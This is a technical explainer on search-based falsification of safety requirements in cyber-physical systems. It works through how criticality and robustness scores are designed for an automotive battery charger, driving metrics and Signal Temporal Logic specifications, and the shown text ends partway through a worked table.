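# Search-based falsification of safety requirements: using optimisation to find conditions under which a system breaks its limits

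## What falsification is and what the engineer starts from

Search-based falsification tests cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Examples include a car's brakes, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system and a battery charger. The tester takes a limit from the system's requirements, simulates the system under many different conditions, and measures how close each run came to breaking the limit. An optimisation method uses those measurements to choose the next conditions, to try to bring later runs closer to breaking it. The aim is to find a counterexample, which is a specific set of conditions under which the simulated system breaks the limit.

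The system under test is a controller, vehicle function or device, usually represented by a simulation model. A parameter configuration assigns one value to every condition that the tester varies, for instance an ambient temperature of 30 °C and an available current of 60 A. The parameter space is the set of all configurations that the requirements should cover.

### A counterexample, a proof or a probability

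*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks. Write x for a configuration, f(x) for the resulting behaviour, and ψ for the set of behaviours that meet the requirement. Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) is outside ψ. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing x with the highest probability p(x), and failure probability estimation means estimating how often f(x) falls outside ψ when x varies as it does in real use. The last two tasks require a model of p, which describes how often each configuration occurs, but falsification does not. For example, an engineer can show that a charger fails at 40 °C without knowing how many cars charge at that temperature.

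Formal verification is more ambitious than any of these, since it aims to prove that no configuration violates the requirement. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains why such proofs are rare in industry. Many industrial systems have no formal model. Where a model exists, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of subsystems. For systems that mix continuous physics with discrete software, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Often an engineer can only simulate the full system.

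One violating run is enough to refute a limit such as "the battery temperature must not exceed 51 °C". Corso and colleagues class this as a safety property, which means that a certain bad event must never occur. A requirement that some good event will eventually occur is harder to refute, because the event might still occur after any finite run ends. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty. For example, "Charging must finish within 7.2 hours" is violated if the charger is still running after 7.2 hours.

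An unsuccessful search does not show that a system is free of faults, as Ramezani points out. *Part-X*, which presents a search algorithm with probabilistic guarantees, describes falsification in general as a best effort that guarantees nothing once the testing budget has run out. Falsification is therefore more a debugging method than a certification method. According to *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (2018), it starts from the assumption that the design contains an error and tries to find it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) objects that even when falsifiers succeed, they tend to converge on a single failure, perhaps the most severe or the most likely, and leave others unexplored.

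### The loop

The procedure is short. In the form that Grujic, Henning and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation*, applied to a battery charger, it runs as follows:

1. The search method proposes a parameter configuration. At the start it has no results to go on, so this may be a random point or the centre of the space.
2. A simulator runs the system under test, together with its environment, in that configuration.
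3. A monitor reads the signals from the run and computes a score for how close the system came to a violation, or how badly it violated the requirement.
4. The search method takes in the score and proposes the next configuration.
5. The cycle repeats until the simulation budget, the number of runs the tester can afford, is gone.

The score has different names in different communities. Grujic and colleagues call it criticality, a number from 0 to 1 where higher is worse. Tools based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, compute a robustness value. This is a signed margin, positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it, so lower is worse. Software testers use the term fitness function, and Corso and colleagues use cost function.

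Testers also differ on when to stop. Ramezani's version of the loop ends at the first violation. Grujic and colleagues continue until they have used the whole budget, to cover as much of the set of failing configurations as possible. The stopping rule affects how to judge a search. If one counterexample is enough, the natural measure is the number of simulations needed to find it, and Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat this number as the main burden in the field. If the engineer wants to know where the failures lie, a method that finds one violation quickly and then keeps searching near it is a poor choice.

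Simulation is the slow part of falsification. Ramezani mentions a class of models that take several hours per run. Testers therefore accept an elaborate method for choosing the next configuration, because an extra second of computation between runs is worthwhile if it saves an hour of simulation.

### What has to exist beforehand

The engineer starts from an executable model of the system. The search method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model can mix differential equations, state machines and compiled code that nobody could analyse on paper. Because the model only approximates the real device, an engineer still has to find out whether a failure found in the model also occurs in the device. However, a simulation is available before the hardware exists, and Ramezani notes that design faults are still comparatively easy and cheap to fix at that stage.

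The requirements must be measurable, so "the battery should not suffer" has to become something a monitor can compute, such as whether the battery exceeds a maximum temperature. A single limit on a single quantity is easy to translate this way. Requirements about order and timing, such as that one event must follow another within two seconds, need a formal language such as temporal logic. Ramezani observes that engineers are generally more comfortable using Simulink, the graphical modelling tool common in the car industry, than writing temporal logic. Software that translates Simulink charts into temporal logic has helped bring falsification to industrial problems.

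Finally, the parameter space needs bounds and a finite number of dimensions. This is simple when each condition stays constant during a run. When an input varies over time, the engineer has to describe its course with a few numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission driven for 50 seconds. They set the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and interpolate in between. Each test drive is then a point in a ten-dimensional box.

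Choosing the bounds and dimensions takes judgement, and Ramezani describes the problems with allowing too much variety in the inputs or too little. If the engineer allows too much, the search may return violations that colleagues dismiss as impossible or irrelevant. Optimisation methods also struggle as the number of parameters grows. But a description that is too limited may leave out the input that would have broken the system, and then no search method can find it.

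### Why simpler tests can fall short

Long before they had optimisers, engineers chose test cases with methods such as boundary value analysis, which tests the extremes of each range, and equivalence testing, which divides the inputs into classes that should behave alike and tries a representative of each. Grujic and colleagues object that both methods assume failures are arranged in a certain way across the space. Ramezani reports that extreme values often do violate specifications, and built a search method that favours them. In the charger, too, the violations lie where ambient temperature and available current are both high, and Grujic and colleagues concede that boundary tests might have found them. But they argue that such tests would not have given the size of the failure region, the connected part of the space in which every configuration violates a requirement, and would probably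 miss a failure region in the middle of a more complicated space. The number of corners, where every parameter is at an extreme, also doubles with each added parameter, from four with two parameters to 1,024 in the ten-parameter test drive.

Uniform random sampling draws configurations with equal chance from the whole space, without assuming where the failures are. Testers use it as the baseline for comparing any search. It needs many runs to measure how often rare failures occur. Suppose a fraction p of configurations fails and the tester runs N configurations drawn this way. The expected number of failures is Np, and chance makes the count vary by about √(Np), so the relative error of the estimated p is about 1/√(Np). An error of 10% requires Np = 100. For p = 1 in 10,000, that means a million runs, the figure Grujic and colleagues cite. At one minute per run, a single computer would need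 almost two years. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, which they consider typical of well-engineered safety-critical systems, the same precision requires a hundred million runs.

These figures are for producing an estimate, but falsification needs only one failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of probability 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs, which is many but far fewer than a million. The charger's failures are much more common. About 0.7% of uniformly random configurations violate a requirement, so a random tester would expect to find one within the first 150 runs or so. A plain grid would also work, since steps of 1 °C and 1 A cover the charger's whole parameter space in 4,186 runs. The charger is a useful example because it is small enough to check, but the case for guided search rests on larger systems. A grid over ten parameters,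 with only ten values for each, has ten billion points.

A score can guide the search only if it differs between nearby points. Briand (2018), in *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*, reproduces Phil McMinn's illustration of a simple climbing method, which looks at the neighbours of its current point, moves to a better one if there is one, and repeats. On a flat landscape, it has no direction to move in. Grujic and colleagues acknowledge that if the criticality had very steep, isolated peaks, sampling would be very unlikely to find them. Their argument against boundary tests and random sampling therefore applies to problems where the failures are too small or too awkwardly placed for those tests to find, but the score begins to rise some distance away from them.

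### Where the method comes from

Falsification has two origins, one in software testing and the other in control engineering and logic. Cohen's *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing* traces the software line to Webb Miller and David Spooner's 1976 work on generating test data automatically. Little followed until Bogdan Korel took up the idea about a decade later. In the late 1990s, DaimlerChrysler became one of the first industrial users, applying search to automated braking and parking systems. One of these studies, Wegener and Bühler's *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing of an Autonomous Parking System*, ran the parking system in generated scenarios, scored each one, and compared two scoring functions. Facebook later used the approach at production scale to test mobile applications.

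The other line began with the question of how to score a logical formula. A run normally either satisfies a temporal-logic requirement or violates it, so the result doesn't show which of two passing runs came closer to failing. In 2009 Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a method for computing how robustly a continuous signal satisfies such a formula, which made it possible to treat falsification as minimising robustness. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a Matlab toolbox in *S-TaLiRo* (2011). A sampler selects inputs, Simulink runs the model, an analyser computes the robustness, and the sampler uses the result to select the next inputs. If time runs out without a violation, the tool returns the run that came closest. They demonstrated it on a heating system for ten rooms, each with its own minimum temperature. The search varied the ten starting temperatures and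 one input signal, and found a run with a robustness of −0.429, where a negative value means a violation. On other complex models, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011) that search guided by robustness produced violations more consistently than uniform sampling.

Breach, a toolbox by Alexandre Donzé, appeared in 2010. Annapureddy and colleagues noted at the time that it could compute robustness but could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models. By 2022 it could, and Ramezani built her methods on it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues count S-TaLiRo and Breach as the field's mature toolchains. They keep the same falsification loop but replace the numerical optimiser with a large language model that uses signal names as well as scores. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on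 14 of 21 benchmark specifications.

### The battery charger

Grujic and colleagues' charger is a Simulink model of an automotive battery management system. The engineering company AKKA supplied the model, and the German research institute OFFIS supplied the search. The model has four parts: a battery, a charging station that delivers current, a charging management function that sets how much current to request, and a charging approval function that starts, pauses and ends the charging.

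Two equations describe most of the battery. Its state of charge rises with the total current that has flowed in, divided by the battery's capacity. Its temperature follows

*m · c · dT_bat/dt = R · I² + A · h · (T_amb − T_bat)*

where *m · c* is the battery's heat capacity, *R* its internal resistance, *I* the charging current, *T_bat* and *T_amb* the battery and ambient temperatures, and *A · h* the rate at which heat passes between the battery and its surroundings. The current always heats the battery. The surroundings cool it only while they are colder than it is. The model leaves out charging losses and self-discharge, and Grujic and colleagues simulate only a healthy battery.

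Charging approval permits charging while the state of charge is below 95% and the battery's temperature and voltage stay within set limits. If either goes outside, charging pauses until the value recovers. The thresholds for pausing and resuming differ slightly, so that the charger does not flicker on and off around a single value. Within those bounds, charging management selects among four modes:

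| Mode | When it applies | Current requested |
|---|---|---|
| Heat up | Battery below 5 °C | 30 A |
| Fast charge | Battery between 5 and 40 °C and between 5% and 85% full | All that is available |
| Slow charge | Permitted charging outside the conditions for heat up and fast charge | 20 A |
| Rest | Charging approval has paused the process | 0 A |

The station delivers the requested current or the maximum available current, whichever is smaller. If the grid can supply only 10 A, the station delivers 10 A during heat up, fast charge and slow charge.

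Charging must take no more than 7.2 hours, and the battery temperature must not exceed 51 °C. Both requirements should hold for every ambient temperature from −5 to 40 °C and every maximum available current from 10 to 100 A. These two values stay constant during a run, so each configuration is a single point in a rectangular parameter space. Every run starts with an empty battery at 20 °C and ends when the battery reaches 95% or after nine hours of simulated time. Grujic and colleagues chose an empty battery to keep the runs comparable, though they grant that it is the worst case and probably rare. The model is deterministic, so the same configuration always gives the same result. The formulas that turn a run into a criticality value are a separate design decision.

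The choice of current creates a conflict between the two requirements. Doubling the current delivers a given charge in half the time, but the term *R · I²* makes the battery produce heat four times as fast. Over the whole charge, the battery produces twice as much heat and has half as long to lose it. A low current keeps the battery cool but risks exceeding the time limit. A high current can also put the time limit at risk, because if the battery heats above 40 °C, the charger drops to 20 A and may pause altogether.

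At an ambient temperature of 40 °C, a battery that has warmed past 40 °C cannot cool back below it, whatever the current, so fast charging does not resume in that run. Grujic and colleagues found that when the available current is also high, the battery either overheats or misses the deadline because charging is interrupted for too long.

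## Scoring one requirement: thresholds, fatal values and scale

If the monitor scored a charger run only as 0 when the battery stayed at or below 51 °C and 1 when it did not, about 99% of the parameter space would score 0. A run that peaked at 50.9 °C would score the same as one that never got above 21 °C, so until the search found a violation by chance, the scores would not direct it towards conditions near those of the hotter run.

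Software testers met this problem in programs that branch on a true-or-false variable, which they call a flag. According to *FlagRemover* (2011), flags create spikes and plateaus in the score, and search then degenerates to random testing. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) illustrates the usual remedy, a distance score, with a program that takes an integer x and prints a special message only if x is 42. Under a pass/fail score, every integer except 42 gets the same score. Under the distance |x − 42|, 99 is better than 100 and 98 is better than 99, so a search that takes small steps towards better scores will reach 42. The hill climber used as a baseline in *SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) changes one input by 1 at each step. Starting from 100, it would reach 42 in 58 moves using the distance, but with a pass/fail score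 it would stop at 100 because neither neighbour scores better.

Replacing a verdict with a graded score doesn't always help the search much. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021), in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance*, graded the true-or-false values in a set of complex Java classes. This improved the search on branches that depended on those values, but there were so few that overall code coverage hardly changed. The charger is an easier case because both of its requirements limit a continuous quantity. The engineer only has to keep the measurement rather than reduce it to pass or fail.

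The score should also keep rising past the limit, unless the tester plans to stop at the first violation. A score that went flat at 51 °C would be the same for a battery that reached 51.1 °C and one that reached 70 °C, so it could not guide a continuing search from mild violations to severe ones. Grujic and colleagues therefore count a run as a violation from 0.8 rather than 1, which leaves the top fifth of the scale to separate runs that only just break a requirement from the worst ones.

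### The linear component

Each requirement gets its own criticality component, a function that turns one measured result into a number from 0 to 1. Call the result r. For the charger, r is either the charging time or the highest battery temperature during the run. Grujic and colleagues chose a straight line with a cap:

*κ(r) = min{(r − r_min) / (r_fatal − r_min), 1}*

Here *r_min* is the bottom of the scale and *r_fatal* is the fatal value, at which the component reaches its maximum of 1. The component should reach the criticality threshold c exactly where r reaches the limit in the requirement, *r_req*. So the engineer sets

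*(r_req − r_min) / (r_fatal − r_min) = c*

and solves for the fatal value:

*r_fatal = r_min + (r_req − r_min) / c*

For charging time, the scale starts at 0 h, the limit is 7.2 h and c is 0.8, so the fatal value is 7.2 / 0.8 = 9 h. A 4.5-hour charge scores 0.5, a 7.2-hour charge scores 0.8, and an 8.1-hour charge scores 0.9. This calculation agrees with the published component.

The temperature component reaches 0.8 at 50 °C rather than at the limit of 51 °C, because its fatal value is miscalculated. Grujic and colleagues start the scale at −5 °C, which they take to be the lowest temperature the battery can reach. The limit is 56 degrees above that, so the fatal value should be −5 + 56 / 0.8 = 65 °C. The published value is 63.75 °C, which is 51 / 0.8. That would be right if the scale started at 0 °C, but the published component, (T + 5) / 68.75, measures from −5 °C.

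| Peak battery temperature | Published component (fatal value 63.75 °C) | Consistent component (fatal value 65 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.364 | 0.357 |
| 50 °C | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 51 °C | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| 63.75 °C | 1 | 0.982 |
| 65 °C | 1 | 1 |

A run that peaks at 50.5 °C therefore meets the requirement but counts as a violation. This errs on the side of caution, since every run above 51 °C still scores more than 0.8. It also does not affect the main finding, because scores in the hot, high-current corner come close to 1, and such runs are violations under either version. The counts are less certain. The 0.7% figure for uniformly random configurations is the share that scored above 0.8, so it may include runs that peaked between 50 and 51 °C. Grujic and colleagues do not say how many.

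The mistake is easy to make because dividing by c works for time, where zero means no time at all. It fails for Celsius because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. In kelvin, 51 °C is 324.15 K, and dividing by 0.8 gives 405.19 K, or about 132 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same step gives about 68 °C. The same battery with the same limit would have a different fatal temperature on each of the three scales. Subtracting *r_min* first gives 65 °C on all three, because the formula then divides a difference between two temperatures rather than a single reading.

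### Where a fatal value should come from

Grujic and colleagues describe the fatal value as an unacceptable one that the system must avoid in any case. That sounds like a fact about batteries. But they obtain the number by scaling the limit, and give no physical reason why 63.75 °C should be worse in kind than 60 °C. The same goes for the corrected 65 °C. Since the formula contains c, a different choice of c moves the fatal values a long way:

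| Criticality threshold c | Fatal temperature | Fatal charging time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107 °C | 14.4 h |
| 0.8 | 65 °C | 9 h |
| 0.9 | 57.2 °C | 8 h |
| 0.95 | 53.9 °C | 7.6 h |

The fatal temperature also depends on *r_min*, the bottom of the scale. Every battery in the study starts at 20 °C, so no run can have a lower peak, and 20 °C would be a reasonable choice for *r_min*. With c still at 0.8, the fatal temperature would then be 58.75 °C. None of these numbers is based on how heat affects the cells.

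A computed fatal value is fine as long as everyone treats it as the top of a scale. It becomes misleading when someone reads a score of 1 as evidence of a catastrophe, or 0.9 as evidence that the battery was halfway to one. Scores can support that reading only if the fatal value comes from outside the formula, for example from the cell maker's test data or from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what harm each kind of failure could cause.

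An outside value will usually not fit a single straight line, because the line through *r_min* and the limit already determines where the score reaches 1. Two lines that meet at the limit solve this:

- for r up to *r_req*: *κ(r) = c · (r − r_min) / (r_req − r_min)*
- for r between *r_req* and *r_fatal*: *κ(r) = c + (1 − c) · (r − r_req) / (r_fatal − r_req)*
- for r above *r_fatal*: *κ(r) = 1*

Suppose tests showed lasting damage to the cells at 60 °C and above. The component would rise from 0 at −5 °C to 0.8 at 51 °C, about 0.014 per degree, and then to 1 at 60 °C, about 0.022 per degree. The limit and the fatal value are now independent, and c only determines how much of the scale covers violations.

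An article on black-box safety validation from the Stanford AI Lab also gives a different rule for each side of failure. To find the most likely failure, the search uses the ordinary cost until a run fails, then favours failing runs with higher probability. The article adds that a single formula with a penalty term may be easier to optimise in practice. The two-line score has a milder version of this difficulty because its slope changes at the limit. If the fatal value were 52 °C, the score would rise by 0.2 per degree above the limit, about fourteen times as fast as below it. Some search methods assume a bound on how fast the score can change, and one steep stretch raises that bound for the whole search space.

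### Plateaus at the top, the bottom and the middle

Saturation is the flattening of a score at its maximum or minimum, so that the search cannot distinguish bad runs from worse ones. With the published component, all runs that peak above 63.75 °C score 1. Substituting the consistent fatal value into the linear formula gives a component of *c · (r − r_min) / (r_req − r_min)* below the cap. Raising c multiplies every score below the cap by the same factor and lowers the value of r at which the score reaches the cap. At c = 0.95, the temperature component would flatten less than three degrees above the limit. Lowering c leaves more room for violations but squeezes the passing runs into a smaller part of the scale, where any noise in the simulator's results may hide small differences between them.

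Charging time has a second source of saturation. Grujic and colleagues give a score of 1 to any charge still unfinished at the nine-hour cut-off, so a battery that would have been ready ten minutes later scores the same as one that would have needed twenty hours. Because the fatal value is also nine hours, the score at least rises smoothly to its maximum. With c = 0.5, the fatal value would be 14.4 hours, and a charge that finished just before nine hours would score 0.62. If unfinished charges still scored 1, the score would jump from 0.62 to 1 at the cut-off. A cut-off before 7.2 hours would be worse, because the monitor could never record a late finish.

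Longer simulations would separate the unfinished charges but take more computing time. A quicker way to rank them is to record how full the battery was at nine hours. For temperature, where the simulator records the true peak, the engineer can drop the cap and let the score approach 1 without reaching it. If x is the number of degrees above the limit, the score *c + (1 − c) · x / (x + 14)* is 0.8 at the limit, 0.9 at 65 °C and about 0.93 at 79 °C, so a hotter run always scores higher. Fine distinctions deep inside the failure region are of little use to a tester looking for its edge, and one of the algorithms in the charger study already ran nearly all its simulations near the maximum.

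The charger's score never falls below about 0.36, because the monitor reports the highest value in the run and even a battery that stays at its initial 20 °C scores 25 / 68.75. This matches the score that Grujic and colleagues report where ambient temperature and current are both low. The overall score is the larger of the temperature and charging-time scores, so charging time cannot affect it until the charge takes more than about 3.3 hours.

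They found another flat region at moderate scores, where the charger keeps cutting the current to hold the temperature down, so the peak temperature barely changes from one configuration to the next. The scale doesn't cause this flat region, so changing c or the fatal value wouldn't remove it. This is a general hazard in testing protective functions, because a controller that works well reduces the variation in the quantity that would guide a search to the conditions where the controller fails.

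### Experiments on the shape of the scale

Linear scaling requires a known minimum and maximum. Software testers often know only the minimum, because the distance to satisfying a condition in a program can be arbitrarily large. They have therefore used curves to map this distance to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of curve turned out to matter.

The distance in question is the branch distance, the kind of measure that Korel introduced and that |x − 42| illustrates. To reach a particular line of code, a run may have to satisfy several nested conditions. Testers count the conditions that still stand in the way and add the branch distance for the one where the run took the wrong turn. Getting past one more condition should always count for more than getting closer to satisfying the current one, so the branch distance has to stay below 1. Yoo, in *Normalisation of Fitness*, a set of lecture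 slides, compares two formulas for this. The usual one in the literature was *1 − 1.001^(−x)*. The alternative, which Andrea Arcuri suggested in 2010, is *x / (x + β)*, where β is any positive number. With β = 1, they give:

| Branch distance x | 1 − 1.001^(−x) | x / (x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 1 (after rounding) | 0.99999 |

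Mathematically, both formulas always give a smaller distance a smaller score, so a method that only compares two inputs to see which is better should behave the same under either formula. In double-precision arithmetic, however, rounding makes the exponential formula give exactly 1 for every distance above about 37,000, which creates a plateau that the raw distance did not have.

For methods that use the size of the difference, the curve matters even without rounding. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse neighbour in order to escape from a dead end. It does so with probability *exp(−Δ/T)*, where Δ is the increase in the score and T is a "temperature" that the method gradually lowers. For a step from distance 10 to distance 11 when T is 0.01, Δ is about 0.001 under the exponential formula, and the method accepts the step 91% of the time. Under *x / (x + 1)*, Δ is about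 0.0076 and it accepts the step 47% of the time. The search therefore wanders far more under the exponential formula, even though the programs and inputs are identical. Yoo reports that annealing took longer with the exponential formula, and attributes this to the search accepting worse neighbours too readily.

*It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance* (Arcuri, 2013) examines the effect of the normalisation formula, mathematically and experimentally, on hill climbing, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, which breed new inputs from the better ones found so far. Arcuri concluded that the usual formula had several flaws that his simpler one avoided. *Evaluating Normalization Functions with Search Algorithms for Solving OCL Constraints* (Ali and Yue, 2014) extends the comparison to constraints on software models. The choice of formula made no difference to random search,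 as expected, or to harmony search, which assembles new candidates partly at random. Harmony search solved every problem under either formula, while random search succeeded less than 38% of the time. Ali and Yue suggest that randomness in creating candidates can mask the effect of the scale.

Since then, *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) has adopted *x / (1 + x)*, citing Arcuri, but Han and colleagues still use the exponential formula. This probably does little harm in their case, because their hill climber and genetic algorithm both select inputs by rank alone. To deal with plateaus, they leave the score as it is and compress the flat parts of the input space, so that a step of the same size moves the search further.

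All of these experiments concern conditions in software, which are a different sort of quantity from a battery's temperature. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) is closer to the charger case. It compares four optimisation methods and three objective functions on benchmark models with temporal-logic requirements. There, too, the best combination depended on the model. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that an engineer should choose the scale together with the search method. Three of the four guided algorithms in the charger study add to each score an allowance for how much higher the score might be nearby, so the size of a difference between scores affects them, as it does annealing. The fourth, simultaneous optimistic optimisation, only checks which scores are higher.

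### When the requirement doesn't name the quantity

Unlike the charger's requirements, "the car must not drive dangerously" doesn't specify what to measure, so researchers on automated driving have developed many criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. Sensors can't measure this risk directly, so each metric measures some part of it.

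The best-known metric is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if they moved as a simple motion model predicts. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. Lower values are worse, but the linear formula still works if the scale runs downwards from a safe value and the engineer floors the score at 0. If the scale starts at 10 seconds, the limit is 2 seconds and c is 0.8, the fatal value happens to be 10 + (2 − 10) / 0.8 = 0 seconds, the collision itself. If the scale started at 12 seconds instead, the fatal value would be −0.5 seconds, which no run can reach, and a crash would score only 0.96. A two-line score with the fatal value fixed at 0 seconds avoids this problem.

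Westhofen and colleagues find that time to collision works well for one car following another but poorly at intersections. If the model treats two cars as points moving at constant speed, it will rarely predict that they reach the same spot at the same instant, even when they are about to cross paths. When it predicts no collision, the metric is infinite. An infinite value scores 0 on the scale above, so a search for dangerous intersections would start on the same kind of plateau that a pass/fail score produces. Modelling the cars at their real size and predicting several possible paths for each both help, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise against relying on this metric alone in cities.

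Their method for choosing metrics begins with the engineer writing down which traffic situations the application covers and what it requires of a metric, such as high sensitivity, a particular output scale or fast computation. Experts then compare these requirements with each metric's known properties. If the aim is to catch as many dangerous situations as possible, the test of a set of metrics is how many truly critical situations all of them miss. This is a stricter standard than a good reputation in traffic research, where the older metrics were developed to study human drivers.

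Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, require evidence both that the metric reflects real criticality and that its threshold is in the right place. For the threshold, they point to a proposal by Junietz, Schneider and Winner in which people label recorded scenarios and a classifier learns the threshold that best reproduces their labels. They also warn that optimising a metric can reveal only dangers that the chosen parameters influence and the simulator computes correctly. If road friction is not among the parameters, the search cannot find a crash that happens only on ice, whatever the metric. Simple metrics such as time to collision involve few factors and are efficient to optimise, whereas richer ones cover more but need more computation.

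This problem partly applies to the charger too. Grujic and colleagues want to avoid high temperatures because they age the battery and can damage its cells. They use peak temperature as a proxy for that damage, but it ignores duration, so ten seconds at 52 °C scores worse than several hours at 50 °C. A battery chemist could say whether that ranking matches the actual damage, and it is better to ask before running the search thousands of times.

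### Checks before the search

The simplest check needs no simulation. The engineer enters five values into the component by hand: the bottom of the scale, a value just below the limit, the limit, a value just above it, and the fatal value. In the charger study, entering a peak of 50.5 °C would have exposed the discrepancy at once, since the published component scores it 0.807. Repeating the calculation in another unit catches scales with a misplaced zero. The engineer can also check whether the limit itself counts as a violation. "Must not exceed 51 °C" permits exactly 51 °C, but a rule that counts scores of 0.8 and above as violations does not. This difference hardly matters for a continuous temperature, but it would for a count of whole events.

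The monitor should also store the raw measurements and compare them directly with the limits. If a run scores 0.8 or more but breaks no limit, or breaks a limit but scores below 0.8, the scoring formula is wrong. An engineer can then correct the formula and rescore the old runs from the stored measurements without repeating the simulations.

A small random sample then shows how the scores are spread. If half of them are identical, they will give the search little guidance over much of the space. Sahin and colleagues used a more systematic test on 23 web services. They started at a random input and changed it slightly at each step, up to a set number of steps, for example 1,000, recording the score each time. They then marked each step as up, down or level, where "level" can include any change smaller than a chosen tolerance. Long level stretches indicate plateaus, and a low correlation between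 successive scores indicates rugged terrain in which a search can get stuck. For the charger, 1,000 steps would use a quarter of the 4,000 runs available to each algorithm, so fewer steps make more sense, and those runs still count as tests.

Whether the score changes smoothly needs a separate check. Grujic and colleagues argue that small changes in current or ambient temperature should not make the charger's results jump. That's plausible for the physics, but the controller switches modes, so a battery at 39.9 °C can draw all the available current while one just above 40 °C gets 20 A. Neurohr and colleagues insist that anyone who assumes smoothness must justify it. They consider the assumption especially doubtful for systems that use machine learning to perceive their surroundings, because a tiny change in the input can change the classification. The engineer can test for smoothness by running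 closely spaced configurations across a region where the controller changes mode. If two neighbours score very differently, a run halfway between them helps to show whether the score is changing steeply or jumping. If the gap stays just as large however close together the runs are, the score is jumping, and a search method that relies on gradual change may miss whatever lies beyond the jump.

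## Scoring requirements about behaviour over time

Each of the charger's scores uses one measurement from a run, either a peak temperature or a finishing time. Many requirements need more than one measurement because they concern the order of events or how long a condition lasts. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) classify such requirements in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* and illustrate them with an aircraft. The aircraft must stay above 1,000 m from three minutes after take-off until two minutes before landing. If the pilot activates the autopilot, it must take full control within 10 seconds. During a climb from 8,000 to 10,000 m, the aircraft must not overshoot its new altitude by more than 20 m.

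### Signal Temporal Logic

The usual formal language for such requirements is Signal Temporal Logic (STL). It combines simple limits on signals using "not", "and", "or" and three operators that have time windows. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment in the window, and "eventually" means it holds at one or more moments. "A until B" means B becomes true at some moment in the window and A holds up to then.

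Each operator has a rule for computing the robustness value, the signed margin that is positive when a run meets the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the standard rules:

| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed, at that moment |
| not A | the value for A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
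| always A | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the window |
| A until B | for each moment in the window, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value so far; then the largest of these |

The charger's temperature requirement becomes "always, battery temperature ≤ 51 °C". Its robustness value is 51 minus the peak temperature, so a peak of 47 °C gives +4 and a peak of 53 °C gives −2. The score has no fatal value or cap, so it does not saturate.

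This scoring works less well for the deadline. The requirement translates directly to "eventually, within 7.2 hours, charge ≥ 95%", and its robustness value is the highest charge reached in that time minus 95. A battery that is 80% full at the deadline scores −15. But the charger stops at 95%, so every battery that finishes on time scores 0, whether it took four hours or seven. The formula is correct, but the finishing time from the previous section guides the search better because it distinguishes between these batteries.

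### A speed limit for 20 seconds

One requirement for the benchmark car with an automatic transmission is that its speed stay at or below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 mph minus the highest speed in that window.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two drives from a standing start, both without braking. The search sets the throttle at seven moments, called control points. In the first drive, the throttle is fully open at the first three control points and closed at the other four. The car peaks at 119.6 mph within the window, which gives a robustness value of about +0.4. It passes 120 mph shortly afterwards, when the limit no longer applies. In the second drive, the throttle stays fully open. The car reaches 120.2 mph at 20 seconds, which gives a robustness value of about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample.

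The violation is hard to find by chance. In the field's annual tool competition, uniform random sampling failed to find it in any of ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

### Requirements that a run can pass trivially

Another transmission requirement has a condition attached: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, then speed must stay below 35 mph for the first 4 seconds. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B". *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) lists similar transmission requirements in both forms. The robustness value is therefore the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak road speed in the first 4 seconds. Some made-up drives show how this behaves:

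| Drive | Peak engine speed (30 s) | Peak road speed (4 s) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, engine idling | 800 rpm | 0 mph | larger of −2,200 and 35 = +35 |
| Full throttle | 4,800 rpm | 45 mph | larger of 1,800 and −10 = +1,800 |
| Brisk start, burst of revs at 25 s | 3,010 rpm | 37 mph | larger of 10 and −2 = +10 |
| Brisk start, low revs throughout | 2,900 rpm | 37 mph | larger of −100 and −2 = −2 |

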